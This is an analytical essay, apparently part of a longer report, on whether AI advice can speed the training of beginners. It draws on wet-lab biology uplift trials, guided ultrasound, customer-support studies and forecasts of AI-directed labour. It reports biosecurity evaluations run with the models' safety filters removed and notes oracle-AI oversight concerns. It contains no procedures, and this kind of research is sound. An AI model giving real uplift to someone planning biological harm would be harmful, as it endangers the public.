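Expert sonographers and physicians labelled about 20,000 frames from about 1,000 patients before the lung software could score a beginner's picture. The surgical tutors learned from recordings of surgeons and less experienced people using the simulator. No such recordings would exist for a process that nobody has carried out. The first workers could make some, but these would show beginners making mistakes. An adviser that could predict how the process behaves might need far fewer than a thousand examples,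 or none. The number needed is unknown and probably depends on how closely the process resembles something people already do.

The software also needed a definition of a good picture. Cardiologists had agreed on the standard views of the heart long before anyone wrote a program to find them, and *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of ultrasound guidance, gives these well-defined views as one reason heart scans have led the field. The designer of a new machine could specify the finished part, but a worker also needs to know what each intermediate stage should look like. Even if the builders of the TEA laser had photographed every stage of their work, they might not have known that the length of one lead was critical.

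Feedback is quick in ultrasound because the picture on the screen is also the product. In many technical jobs, workers can't judge the product's quality until much later. The Glasgow physicists waited more than an hour to learn whether they had hung a sapphire crystal properly, and a mistake in chipmaking may appear only in the finished chip. Sensors could shorten that wait, but for a new process, someone would first have to run experiments to find out which early readings predict the final result.

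Mistakes did little harm in these studies. A badly aimed ultrasound probe wastes a minute, and damage to a simulated brain has no consequences. Mistakes in a chip factory can do much more harm, so spoken guidance might not have persuaded TSMC's managers to let trainees do more than watch. Trainees can make mistakes safely on a simulator, as they could on rejected engine parts at Lockland, but programmers can build one only for a process whose behaviour they already understand well.

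A new process would therefore start without recordings of experts, and might also lack a known target for each stage, quick feedback or the chance to make mistakes without much loss. Machine guidance is much better suited to copying an existing process. TSMC already had experts to record and knew what good wafers looked like, so this kind of guidance could probably have helped its American trainees more than it would help the first people to run a completely new kind of factory. Even then, a program trained at one plant might do less well in another, as the heart software did when it moved from hospitals to country towns.

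## Trials of AI advice to beginners in a biology laboratory

Ultrasound software can guide a beginner because it analyses the same picture that the beginner is trying to improve. A chatbot can answer questions about almost any task, including tasks that nobody has recorded experts doing, but it relies on what its user types or photographs. Several research groups have tested whether chatbot advice lets beginners do laboratory biology that used to require years of training, which could speed up science but could also help somebody planning harm. They call the improvement over ordinary sources such as the internet "uplift".

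In early 2025 there was good reason to expect AI advice to help beginners a lot. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving in their own specialities, according to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. But the test did not measure whether a beginner who could consult o3 would do any better at the bench.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

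In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many probably knew some of the theory.

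The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

The trial had five tasks. A warm-up tested whether participants could measure small amounts of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to produce a harmless virus. The last was a laboratory measurement. Participants could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but they had to do well enough at growing cells before attempting the virus task.

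Staff gave participants safety training and stated the goal of each task, but did not teach them how to do it. Participants had to find a method themselves, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. The researchers blocked e-mail and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post on them, to imitate a person learning laboratory skills with no outside help. A teacher would also have made the two groups harder to compare, by helping both with mistakes that AI might have prevented. The trial is therefore a demanding test of on-screen advice, but it does not represent a workplace well, because a beginner there would normally have a supervisor.

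Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the filters that companies normally use to block sensitive biology questions, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of the result.

### Nine people finished

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so, and five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for the separate tasks:

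| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Laboratory measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8 per cent, ahead of the internet group's. Hong and colleagues calculate that the data are consistent with AI having multiplied the chance of finishing by anything from about a quarter to 2.6. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6 per cent, the AI group's could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 17 per cent.

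The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish, but far fewer did. At the success rate they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It could rule out a very large benefit from AI, but it could easily have missed a smaller, useful one.

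At least nine people across the two groups succeeded at both the DNA task and the virus task. About four would have done so if success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, so some beginners were probably much better than others, with or without AI. An employer that needs only a few capable people could train more than it needs and keep the best, so it may not have to wait as long as the average beginner's progress would suggest.

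### Signs of a smaller benefit

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 6 per cent of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider, with 79.7 per cent succeeding in the AI group and 62.5 per cent in the internet group.

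The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. The six days is an average over everyone in each group, including those who had not succeeded by the end. Part of the difference therefore comes from more AI users succeeding, and successful AI users did not necessarily finish six days ahead of successful internet users.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI made a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent chance that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Pooling the tasks uses more of the data than counting the nine people who finished, but five tasks are a small basis for generalising to a typical one. AI most likely gave a modest benefit,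 though under the model there is about a one-in-seven chance that it gave none.

The researchers also divided the tasks into steps and recorded how far each participant got. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed each step except the last one in the DNA task, which made 21 of the 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants could reach the later steps of a task only by completing the earlier ones, so an advantage at the start would show up at every later step, and AI users were more likely to start the tasks. The AI seems to have helped people work out where to begin, which is more useful to a novice working alone than to a trainee with a supervisor.

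### The hands-on task was the easier one

More than half of the internet group grew cells successfully within eight weeks with no mentor, a much higher rate than the researchers had expected. Tacit knowledge seems like it should matter most in this task, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, who shows them how to avoid contamination and how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Some of that skill is somatic, in Collins's sense.

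The DNA task, by contrast, depended heavily on explicit knowledge. Participants had to choose the right pieces and materials before they handled anything, and the models often gave wrong answers about these choices. AI users first requested materials sooner than internet users did, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Feedback was also slow, since participants could wait up to a day to learn whether they had assembled the DNA correctly.

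In the trial, AI helped most with a task that needed practised hands and failed to help with one that needed correct information. This pattern suggests a different reading from the common one, that chatbots cannot convey hands-on skill. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reported an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

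Perfect AI advice on the DNA task would not have removed the whole difficulty, though. Even if all 77 people in the AI group had passed that task, at most 18 per cent could have completed all three core tasks, because only 18 per cent managed the virus task. The figure might have been a little higher if people had spent the time they saved on the virus task. The results don't show whether the rest failed the virus task because of bad advice, clumsy technique or a late start. The researchers released the tasks on different dates, so participants had less time for the later ones.

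The eight-week trial may have been too short. Beginners who fail after 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, might succeed after 500, and a person in a new job would normally have that long. The trial cannot show how long beginners would need to become reliable.

### What participants found helpful

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful source, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey techniques such as keeping a sample clean better than text does. That fits Collins's idea of ostensive knowledge, which people pass on by showing. Both groups could watch videos of experts, so AI could give an advantage only by adding to what beginners could already learn that way.

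The ranking may understate the value of AI. Participants could choose among several models from three companies, so those who valued AI highly may have divided their preferences among the models, while YouTube had no close rival. Participants also used AI more often than any single internet source, sending an average of 23 prompts a day.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it had. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard work. The internet group may have imagined a more helpful chatbot than the one the AI group used.

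### Ten employees at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory that allowed human help. The researchers asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a common three-day procedure in which harmless bacteria make a particular protein. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet.

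On the first attempt, three of the five AI users finished, compared with one of the five people without AI. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four AI users and three of the others had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in samples from three of the AI users and two of the others.

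Specialists stepped in when participants were stuck, for instance by helping them write another question to the AI without telling them the next step. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the success rates hard to interpret. Seven of the ten finished within two attempts, far more than the 6 per cent who completed the core tasks at Active Site. The specialists' help could partly explain the difference, but the procedure was also much shorter, and participants had a standard set of materials with everything they needed.

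Unlike the surgical trials in Montreal, neither study had a group taught by a person throughout, so we can't tell how much of the Active Site participants' difficulty a good teacher would have removed, or how close the AI came to replacing one. For a company planning to train a workforce, comparing the AI with a teacher would be more useful than comparing it with the internet.

### Much better answers on paper

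AI made a much larger difference when the work stayed on paper or on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The beginners were right about 5 per cent of the time without AI and more than 17 per cent of the time with access to several models.

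The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy. The odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rose about fourfold, while the share of right answers rose about 3.5-fold. The effect is still large, and its range of uncertainty, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

The beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison probably favors the beginners somewhat. Most of the people who answered the written questions were paid staff who did so for two months, and some participants had experience testing AI models. They may have been better at getting answers from a chatbot than the average newcomer to a laboratory.

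AI made no clear difference in one long design task, where the group without it scored slightly higher (58 per cent against 53). Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the published paper containing the key information. They think this meant participants had to read rather than search, which left the AI less to add. A mistake in the instructions to participants and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable, but the explanation is plausible. Much of an adviser's value may lie in finding the right document, in which case a worker who already has a complete plan would gain less from one.

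The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar effect on written plans. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that people with no scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult laboratory procedure, compared with those who used only the internet.

These studies found a larger effect on written work, with an odds ratio above 4, than at the bench, where the chance of success rose by an uncertain 1.4-fold. The two figures are not directly comparable. An odds ratio almost equals a ratio of success rates when few people succeed, but is noticeably larger when half or more succeed, as they did at growing cells. The 1.25-fold difference in success rates for growing cells corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8, which narrows the gap only a little.

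Some of the gap between answers to written questions and results in the laboratory arises because each question is scored separately, while a laboratory result depends on a long chain of steps. Small errors compound along that chain, as they do in a chip factory. AI advice that made every step slightly more reliable could therefore raise the success rate a good deal, but advice would not help a beginner who kept failing at a step it did not improve. Errors do less damage in a laboratory than in a chip factory when beginners can repeat steps and can tell which one went wrong.

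### Wrong answers and users who could not tell

Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often lacked the knowledge to notice a wrong or incomplete answer, or to decide what to ask next. Experts can discard bad suggestions and pursue good ones, which may be why AI seems to help trained researchers more readily than it helped these participants. The Active Site trial included no trained people, so it cannot test this explanation.

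Beginners can also fail to use a good answer. In the written study, models alone often outscored beginners with AI. On a set of molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 49 per cent, experts without AI 33 per cent, and beginners with AI 25 per cent. Most of the beginners tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. They probably rejected some correct answers, or asked questions in ways that did not produce them. On a set of very hard general questions, however, beginners with AI scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21 per cent.

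A superhuman adviser would rarely be wrong, so trusting it too much would no longer be a danger, but beginners could still trust it too little. The Glasgow physicists had reason to be patient because they had spent a week beside Checkhov. A beginner at a screen would have only the adviser's record of being right as a reason for patience.

Using the AI more did not clearly help beginners. At Active Site, neither the amount of text that participants exchanged with the models nor the number of pictures they uploaded predicted success at growing cells. But AISI reports that in its internal studies, beginners with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. AISI has not published the numbers or said how a group without AI did. Its result may also reflect determination, if more determined people both ask more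 questions and succeed more often. The Active Site result is hard to interpret too, because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help.

### An adviser that cannot see the bench

The models at Active Site had no information about an experiment unless a participant described or photographed it. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. A beginner who doesn't realise that something looks wrong won't think to photograph it, and that is when a supervisor walking past would be most useful. Mismatched salience, as in Collins's Glasgow case, is therefore a serious problem for chatbot advice, because the user has to raise the issue first.

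The Los Alamos researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and speech, expecting untrained people to prefer it to text. Volunteers found it distracting, had trouble pointing the camera at their work, and mostly went back to written instructions. The AI also told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, often enough that the researchers called this the "red-button" problem. When they switched to a text-only model that could search for information at length, this error seemed to disappear, though users complained that the model's long answers slowed them down.

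That trouble probably came more from the product than from the idea. According to AISI, mid-2025 models were the first to beat experts at answering novices' questions about laboratory photographs, and Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect vision and speech to be essential to a good laboratory assistant. However, a prepared photograph with a clear question is much easier to interpret than a live view of a cluttered bench, and the guided ultrasound programs needed thousands of labelled images to judge a single kind of picture.

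### What the forecasters expected

While the Active Site trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its results. They were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the predictions with what happened:

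| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, even for beginners who had no AI. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck. But specialists who have forgotten what it was like to learn a skill may well underestimate how hard it is. Active Site's own planners expected too many people to finish the sequence and too few to manage the cells. Experts may therefore overestimate or underestimate how long a new workforce will need.

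When Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters again, after they had seen the result, the median forecast for the AI group was 7 per cent in a repeat with 2026 models and 11 per cent in a repeat in 2030. Those are small gains for several years of AI progress, and the forecasters based their forecasts on a trial whose result was compatible with anything from 1.6 to 17 per cent.

### Lessons from running the trial, and the missing repeat

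Luca Righetti of METR, who co-authored the trial, noted that four new leading models appeared while it was under way, and that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He proposed running trials about twice a year to check how far companies can rely on the quick written tests they run on each model in between. Staffing was a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, between his estimates for two well-known written tests ($0.4 million and $2.9 million), but it took four people more than a year of concentrated work.

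He also warned against treating the result as conclusive. The trial may have understated what the models could do, because participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well and other people may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Trials of expert teams working on new problems would be more informative about some risks, but he expects them to be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at something new is harder to define. He urged companies to build their protections before a trial shows that they are needed.

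Nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial of beginners using 2026 models. The evidence on newer models comes from tests of their answers, not of how people perform when they follow the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues gave newer models questions from the 2025 trial and report that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. For the DNA task, they found that a 2026 model recommended the right pieces and method, where an older one had recommended the wrong ones. In the same month, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which an AI has to interpret raw data from routine experiments, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

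*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and names a lack of hands-on skill as a remaining barrier for non-experts. This fairly describes the published trials, but they tested models that often gave wrong answers. If a repeat with accurate models greatly raised the success rate on the DNA task but barely changed it on the virus task, that would suggest that beginners had lacked good advice for the first and practice for the second. The forecasters' 7 per cent seems too low to me if the newer models' answers are as good as Rodriguez and colleagues report, though 18 per cent managed the virus task in 2025, which suggests that most beginners would still fall short within eight weeks.

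## The proposal that AI could direct human workers

The beginners in the laboratory trials got help only when they thought to ask for it. An adviser that watched them work could have offered help without being asked. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to advise manual workers in this way on a very large scale. Their paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, is about how fast physical production could grow once AI can do most mental work. They think robots will eventually do nearly all physical work, but that for some time before then people will do it with AI telling them what to do.

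AI-directed labour might shorten the wait for skilled people, because a worker who hears each instruction when it is needed may not have to learn the whole job.

### Cameras, microphones and constant advice

Workers would carry sensors, such as a phone with a camera and a microphone. An AI would follow what each person did and give them specific advice in real time. It would also use the recordings to work out better methods for whole factories, and to coordinate people on complicated projects by tracking their progress and changing the plan as they went. Davidson and Hadshar think this stage will probably come before fully automated factories because it needs only better thinking from AI, not new machinery. They say employers could in principle introduce it quite quickly, but that the pace would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt.

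An AI watching the Glasgow group's vacuum chamber could have told them, without being asked, that their thread was too long. The volunteers at Los Alamos who tried a chatbot that could see and talk found it distracting, so an AI would also have to give its advice at the right time and in the right amount.

The scheme only partly fits the idea of an oracle. The adviser leaves all physical action to people. But an oracle's safety depends partly on people deciding whether to act on its answers, and a worker who follows hundreds of spoken instructions a day has little time to judge each one. Davidson and Hadshar present the scheme as a forecast, not as a safety measure. They add that higher productivity might mean that workers lose freedom and other things that people value.

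### How the tenfold estimate fits together

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold by multiplying three gains:

| Gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 | Studies in which the very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 | Studies of how much productivity varies between firms |
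| More manual workers | About 2 | A guess at the effect of people moving from office work to manual work |

The product is 12, which they round to about 10. They call the paper a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

The figure for better workers comes from two studies of how much employees in the same job differ. In one, which covered mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the mean output, so a worker three standard deviations above it would produce 1.6 times the mean. The corresponding figure from the other study is 1.9 times. The estimate assumes that AI could bring the average worker up to three standard deviations above the mean, a level that only about one worker in 740 reaches if performance follows a bell curve.

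For firms, Davidson and Hadshar use productivity two standard deviations above average, which is 1.7 to 3.7 times the average according to three papers. They go no higher because AI without advanced robots could not quickly improve things like the quality of a firm's machines. The total gain would be 1.6 × 1.7 × 2, or about 5, with the lowest figures in their sources, and 1.9 × 3.7 × 2, or about 14, with the highest.

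The gains from better workers and better-run firms probably overlap. A firm may be very productive partly because it employs better people, and if so, multiplying the two factors counts some of the gain twice. If the firm figure already included the whole gain from better workers, the total would be 6.

The gain from extra workers looks the least certain. People who left office jobs would be beginners at manual work, but the estimate counts them as fully productive. They would also need tools and space. Doubling the crews at Calship without adding cranes or shipways would not have doubled the number of ships built.

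Even if the tenfold figure is right, it measures how much people could produce in work they already do. The gap between an average welder and an excellent one is between two trained people doing a familiar job. It does not show how long the average welder would take to catch up, or how long somebody who has never welded would take to become average. Davidson and Hadshar describe a one-time gain and do not estimate how long it would take to arrive. Their estimate could therefore be right, and staffing a new kind of factory could still take years.

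### What happened to customer-support agents

The best evidence on whether live advice can bring ordinary workers closer to the level of the best workers comes from office work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) uses data on 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large company that sells business software. Most of the agents were in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses in typed chats of about 40 minutes. Between late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model. It followed each chat, suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore, and linked to the company's technical documents. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who did not yet have it.

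Agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced agents, and 36 per cent for the least skilled fifth. The most skilled agents did not solve significantly more problems, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Older articles often quote figures from the 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which gave gains of 14 per cent on average and 34 per cent for novices.

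A gain of 15 per cent is far less than the doubling that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better workers. By the measure in their first study, it would move an average worker up by three-quarters of a standard deviation, but their estimate assumes a rise of three. The comparison is rough because workers vary more in some jobs than in others.

The assistant was also weak by current standards, and agents followed only 38 per cent of its suggestions. The fifth of agents who followed it most closely gained close to 25 per cent, while the fifth who followed it least gained 10 per cent, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. A better AI with more willing users would probably achieve more. But the best agents hardly gained at all, so the study provides no support for the possibility, which Davidson and Hadshar allow for, that AI could take people beyond the best human performance.

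The results for new agents matter more for the question of waiting. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. On the main measure, new agents in both groups began at about 1.8 solved problems an hour. Those with the assistant reached 2.5 after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. The assistant's advice therefore replaced roughly four to eight months of experience, depending on the comparison. These are simple averages, and managers chose who got the assistant, so part of the difference may be because they gave it to stronger recruits.

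The agents seem to have retained some of the skill. When the software failed, those who had been using it still finished their chats faster than they had before they got it. The gain was small when the failure came one month after they started and larger after three months, and it appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely. Failures were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The surgical students in Montreal, who kept little of their lead without the AI coach, had trained for only one session. People may need to follow advice for months before they can work well without it.

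A later experiment in Alibaba's customer service was less encouraging. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that an AI assistant improved conversations between agents and customers but not how well agents resolved the underlying problems. The assistant also disrupted the work of the best agents.

Typed chat is about the easiest work for an AI to direct, because the AI can write the reply and the human agent only has to approve it. An AI can tell a welder to move more slowly, but the welder still has to be able to do it. The gain measured in the support study probably understates what future AI could achieve, because the study used an old model, but it probably overstates the gain to expect in factory work, because the task required no manual skill. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

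### Limits outside the technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that better AI would by itself bring rapid change. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and a later guide to it, they argue that people benefit from a technology when they deploy it, and that much of what slows deployment lies outside the technology. After a method is invented, somebody has to build a useful product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws may have to change. They think an AI that improved its own design would still face these limits. As an example, they point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

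Part of their argument is that people gain some knowledge only by using a thing. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a discussion of the essay, quotes their remark that "much knowledge is tacit in organizations and is not written down". On this view, AI products in many fields will improve only with feedback from real use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan adds that tests of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful, and the biology trials support this point.

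Their argument is stronger for a whole economy than for one determined employer, who need not wait for other firms to be persuaded or, in many cases, for the law to change. In the average team at the support company, the share of agents with the assistant rose from 5 per cent in October 2020 to 70 per cent in January 2021, even though only two people taught the three-hour introductory course and a fixed budget limited the number of users. Agents took longer to rely on the assistant. The most reluctant followed fewer than a fifth of its suggestions at first, and raised that share by more than half over five months.

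Davidson and Hadshar would probably reply that the cameras would collect knowledge that nobody had written down. An AI that watched a thousand workers could notice what the good ones did differently and pass on one person's discovery to everybody else the same day. This seems a good answer for work that people already do well somewhere, but it helps less when there are no good workers to watch yet.

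Narayanan and Kapoor also think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so they would not accept the premise of an adviser far better than any human expert. But they mean their point about outside limits to hold even if AI learned to improve itself, so a reader who accepts the premise can still take that point seriously.

### What a worker has to know already

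The economist David Autor is more optimistic about AI advice, but only for people who have some training. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argues that AI, unlike earlier software, is good at acquiring tacit knowledge and could help people without elite qualifications take on decisions now made by doctors, lawyers and engineers. He thinks it can extend a person's expertise but cannot replace the basic training behind it.

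He imagines replacing the fuse box in his own nineteenth-century house by following a video, with no electrical experience. His fuse box differs from the one in the video, and he risks a shock or a fire. An electrician could have made good use of the same video. Similarly, he thinks an experienced medical worker guided by AI might learn to use a new kind of catheter, while an untrained person would need an expert nearby as soon as something unexpected happened.

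The fuse box example counts more against recorded instructions than against live ones. A video cannot adjust to the viewer's own fuse box, but an AI looking through a camera could notice how that box differs and change its advice. The beginner would still have to make each movement correctly the first time, and a camera cannot pick up some warnings, such as the feel of a screw about to strip. Autor's claim therefore holds best where a mistake is dangerous and the worker has to feel what is going wrong.

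The evidence from other cases is mixed. Most of the people who succeeded with the guided lung scanner already worked in health care, which fits his view. The calutron operators had no comparable background, but other people handled anything unusual.

If Autor is right, moving office workers into manual jobs would add much less than Davidson and Hadshar assume, at least at first, because these workers would have the weakest foundations for the work. Autor expects AI mainly to help people move the other way, from routine or hands-on jobs towards making expert decisions.

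He also cites an experiment in which radiologists did not make better diagnoses when they were given an AI's predictions, even though the predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the radiologists. They often overrode the AI when it was confident, and deferred to it when it was uncertain and their own judgement was better. Davidson and Hadshar could answer that a worker who simply follows directions would not override the AI. That would be an improvement only if the AI was right more often than the worker, including about things it could not see or feel.

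### Two invented examples

How much time advice saves depends on which part of the work it changes, and two invented examples show this.

Suppose a project takes ten months, four for planning and six for building. If an adviser supplies a perfect plan immediately, the project takes six months. Removing a fraction p of a project's time makes it 1/(1 − p) times as fast, so removing the 40 per cent spent on planning makes this one 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast. A cleverer planner could not shorten it further, since planning already takes no time. To make the whole project ten times as fast, the adviser would also have to cut the building from six months to one. That would require Davidson and Hadshar's full sixfold gain from better workers and better-run organisations (2 × 3), starting on the first day of building.

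Now suppose that the building consists of ten similar units, and that labour per unit falls by 20 per cent each time the number of units built doubles. Taking the labour in the first unit as 1, the tenth takes about 0.48, and all ten together take 6.32. If good advice let the workforce start at the level it would otherwise have reached at unit 8, its ten units would take as much labour as units 8 to 17 would have taken without the advice. The first would take 0.51 and the last 0.40, for a total of 4.49, a saving of 29 per cent.

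A head start of this kind would save the largest share of labour on short production runs. It would save 49 per cent of the labour on a single unit but only about 10 per cent on a hundred, because a workforce without advice gets past the labour-intensive early units anyway. A team that needs one working prototype would therefore save a larger share of its labour than a shipyard with orders for 300 vessels.

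If the six months of building were spent on these ten units, and labour alone set the pace, the advice would cut that time to about 4.3 months. Combined with instant planning, it would make the project about 2.3 times as fast.

Whether advice could provide such a head start depends, as in the shipyards, on how much of the early improvement comes from better equipment and how much from workers getting faster. The new support agents began at the same level as the others and then improved faster, so they did not get a head start in this sense.

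### When nobody has done the work before

The support assistant depended on what human agents had already learned. Its makers trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents. When it had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion. It shortened chats most, by 14 per cent, for moderately rare problems, which an individual agent seldom met but the records covered well. For the most common problems the reduction was about 10 per cent, probably because most agents already knew the answers. The first workers on a completely new process would be like an agent facing a question that no agent had ever answered, because an adviser would have no earlier workers' experience to pass on.

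Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the product and the questions in their study were fairly stable. They warn that where things change quickly, an AI trained on old records might pass on outdated methods. They also found that the best agents followed the AI's suggestions more often over time, even though the quality of their chats declined. If top agents stop working out their own answers, later versions of the assistant will have fewer new solutions to learn from. A factory whose workers did only what the AI told them could have a similar problem, unless the AI deliberately tried out different methods.

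Besides using records, a superhuman adviser could predict from theory how a new machine would behave, or run a simulation many times and remove the worst mistakes from the plan before anybody built anything. How well this works would depend on how well people, or the AI, understand the physics. It is much easier to calculate how an electrical circuit will behave than how a greased thread will slip on a crystal.

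Choosing an easier design is probably more reliable than either. An adviser that knows who will do the work could accept a heavier or less efficient machine in exchange for looser tolerances, standard parts and operations that local workers already do every day, then use job breakdown for whatever is still unfamiliar. If one design needs welders with two years of training and another needs only bolts, the bolted one may be the better plan even if it performs worse. A buyer who needs the most advanced chip does not have this option.

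Live direction would also speed up the learning that people cannot avoid. If twenty teams tried the new process in parallel, the AI could compare their results after each round and give every team the best method for the next. This would save time when people need many trials, but it would not shorten each trial. If a trial takes a month, the teams would still wait a month for each round of results.

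### Replacing the hands

Davidson and Hadshar accept that AI direction can make human workers only so efficient. Once workers reach that limit, they expect demand for physical labour to fund better robots, until robots do every manual task better than the best people. This would largely remove the training problem, because each human welder has to practise, whereas the software that lets one robot weld can run on every other robot of the same kind.

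The first robot still has to learn. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to change later than mental work, partly because data about physical tasks are expensive to collect. Cameras worn by AI-directed workers might supply some of the data, though video does not record how hard a hand presses.

Factories also need time to make the robots. Davidson and Hadshar put the number of humanoid robots produced by 2025 at under 100,000, and the latest doubling of the world's robots of all kinds took six years. They estimate that with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year, although at one point they say a few years. Going from 100,000 to 100 million takes ten doublings, or ten years at one a year. They expect robots to get cheaper as output grows, and so to double faster. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, as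 they suggest for the whole economy, the same increase would take a little over five years. Factories that now make other things could also switch to robots, which would shorten the early years. In the meantime, people would probably have to learn and do much of the new work.

In 2024, Autor thought that affordable robots for physically demanding work in unpredictable places were still a long way off, and he cited the long failure to deliver driverless cars. That example is now weaker, because driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. He also excluded tightly controlled factories from his claim, and the owner of a new plant can design it to suit robots.

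An oracle AI, which only answers questions, could design robots and write their software but not operate them. People would have to build the first robots and get them working, so a plan to use robots to avoid the need for skilled workers would still have to wait for skilled workers at the start.
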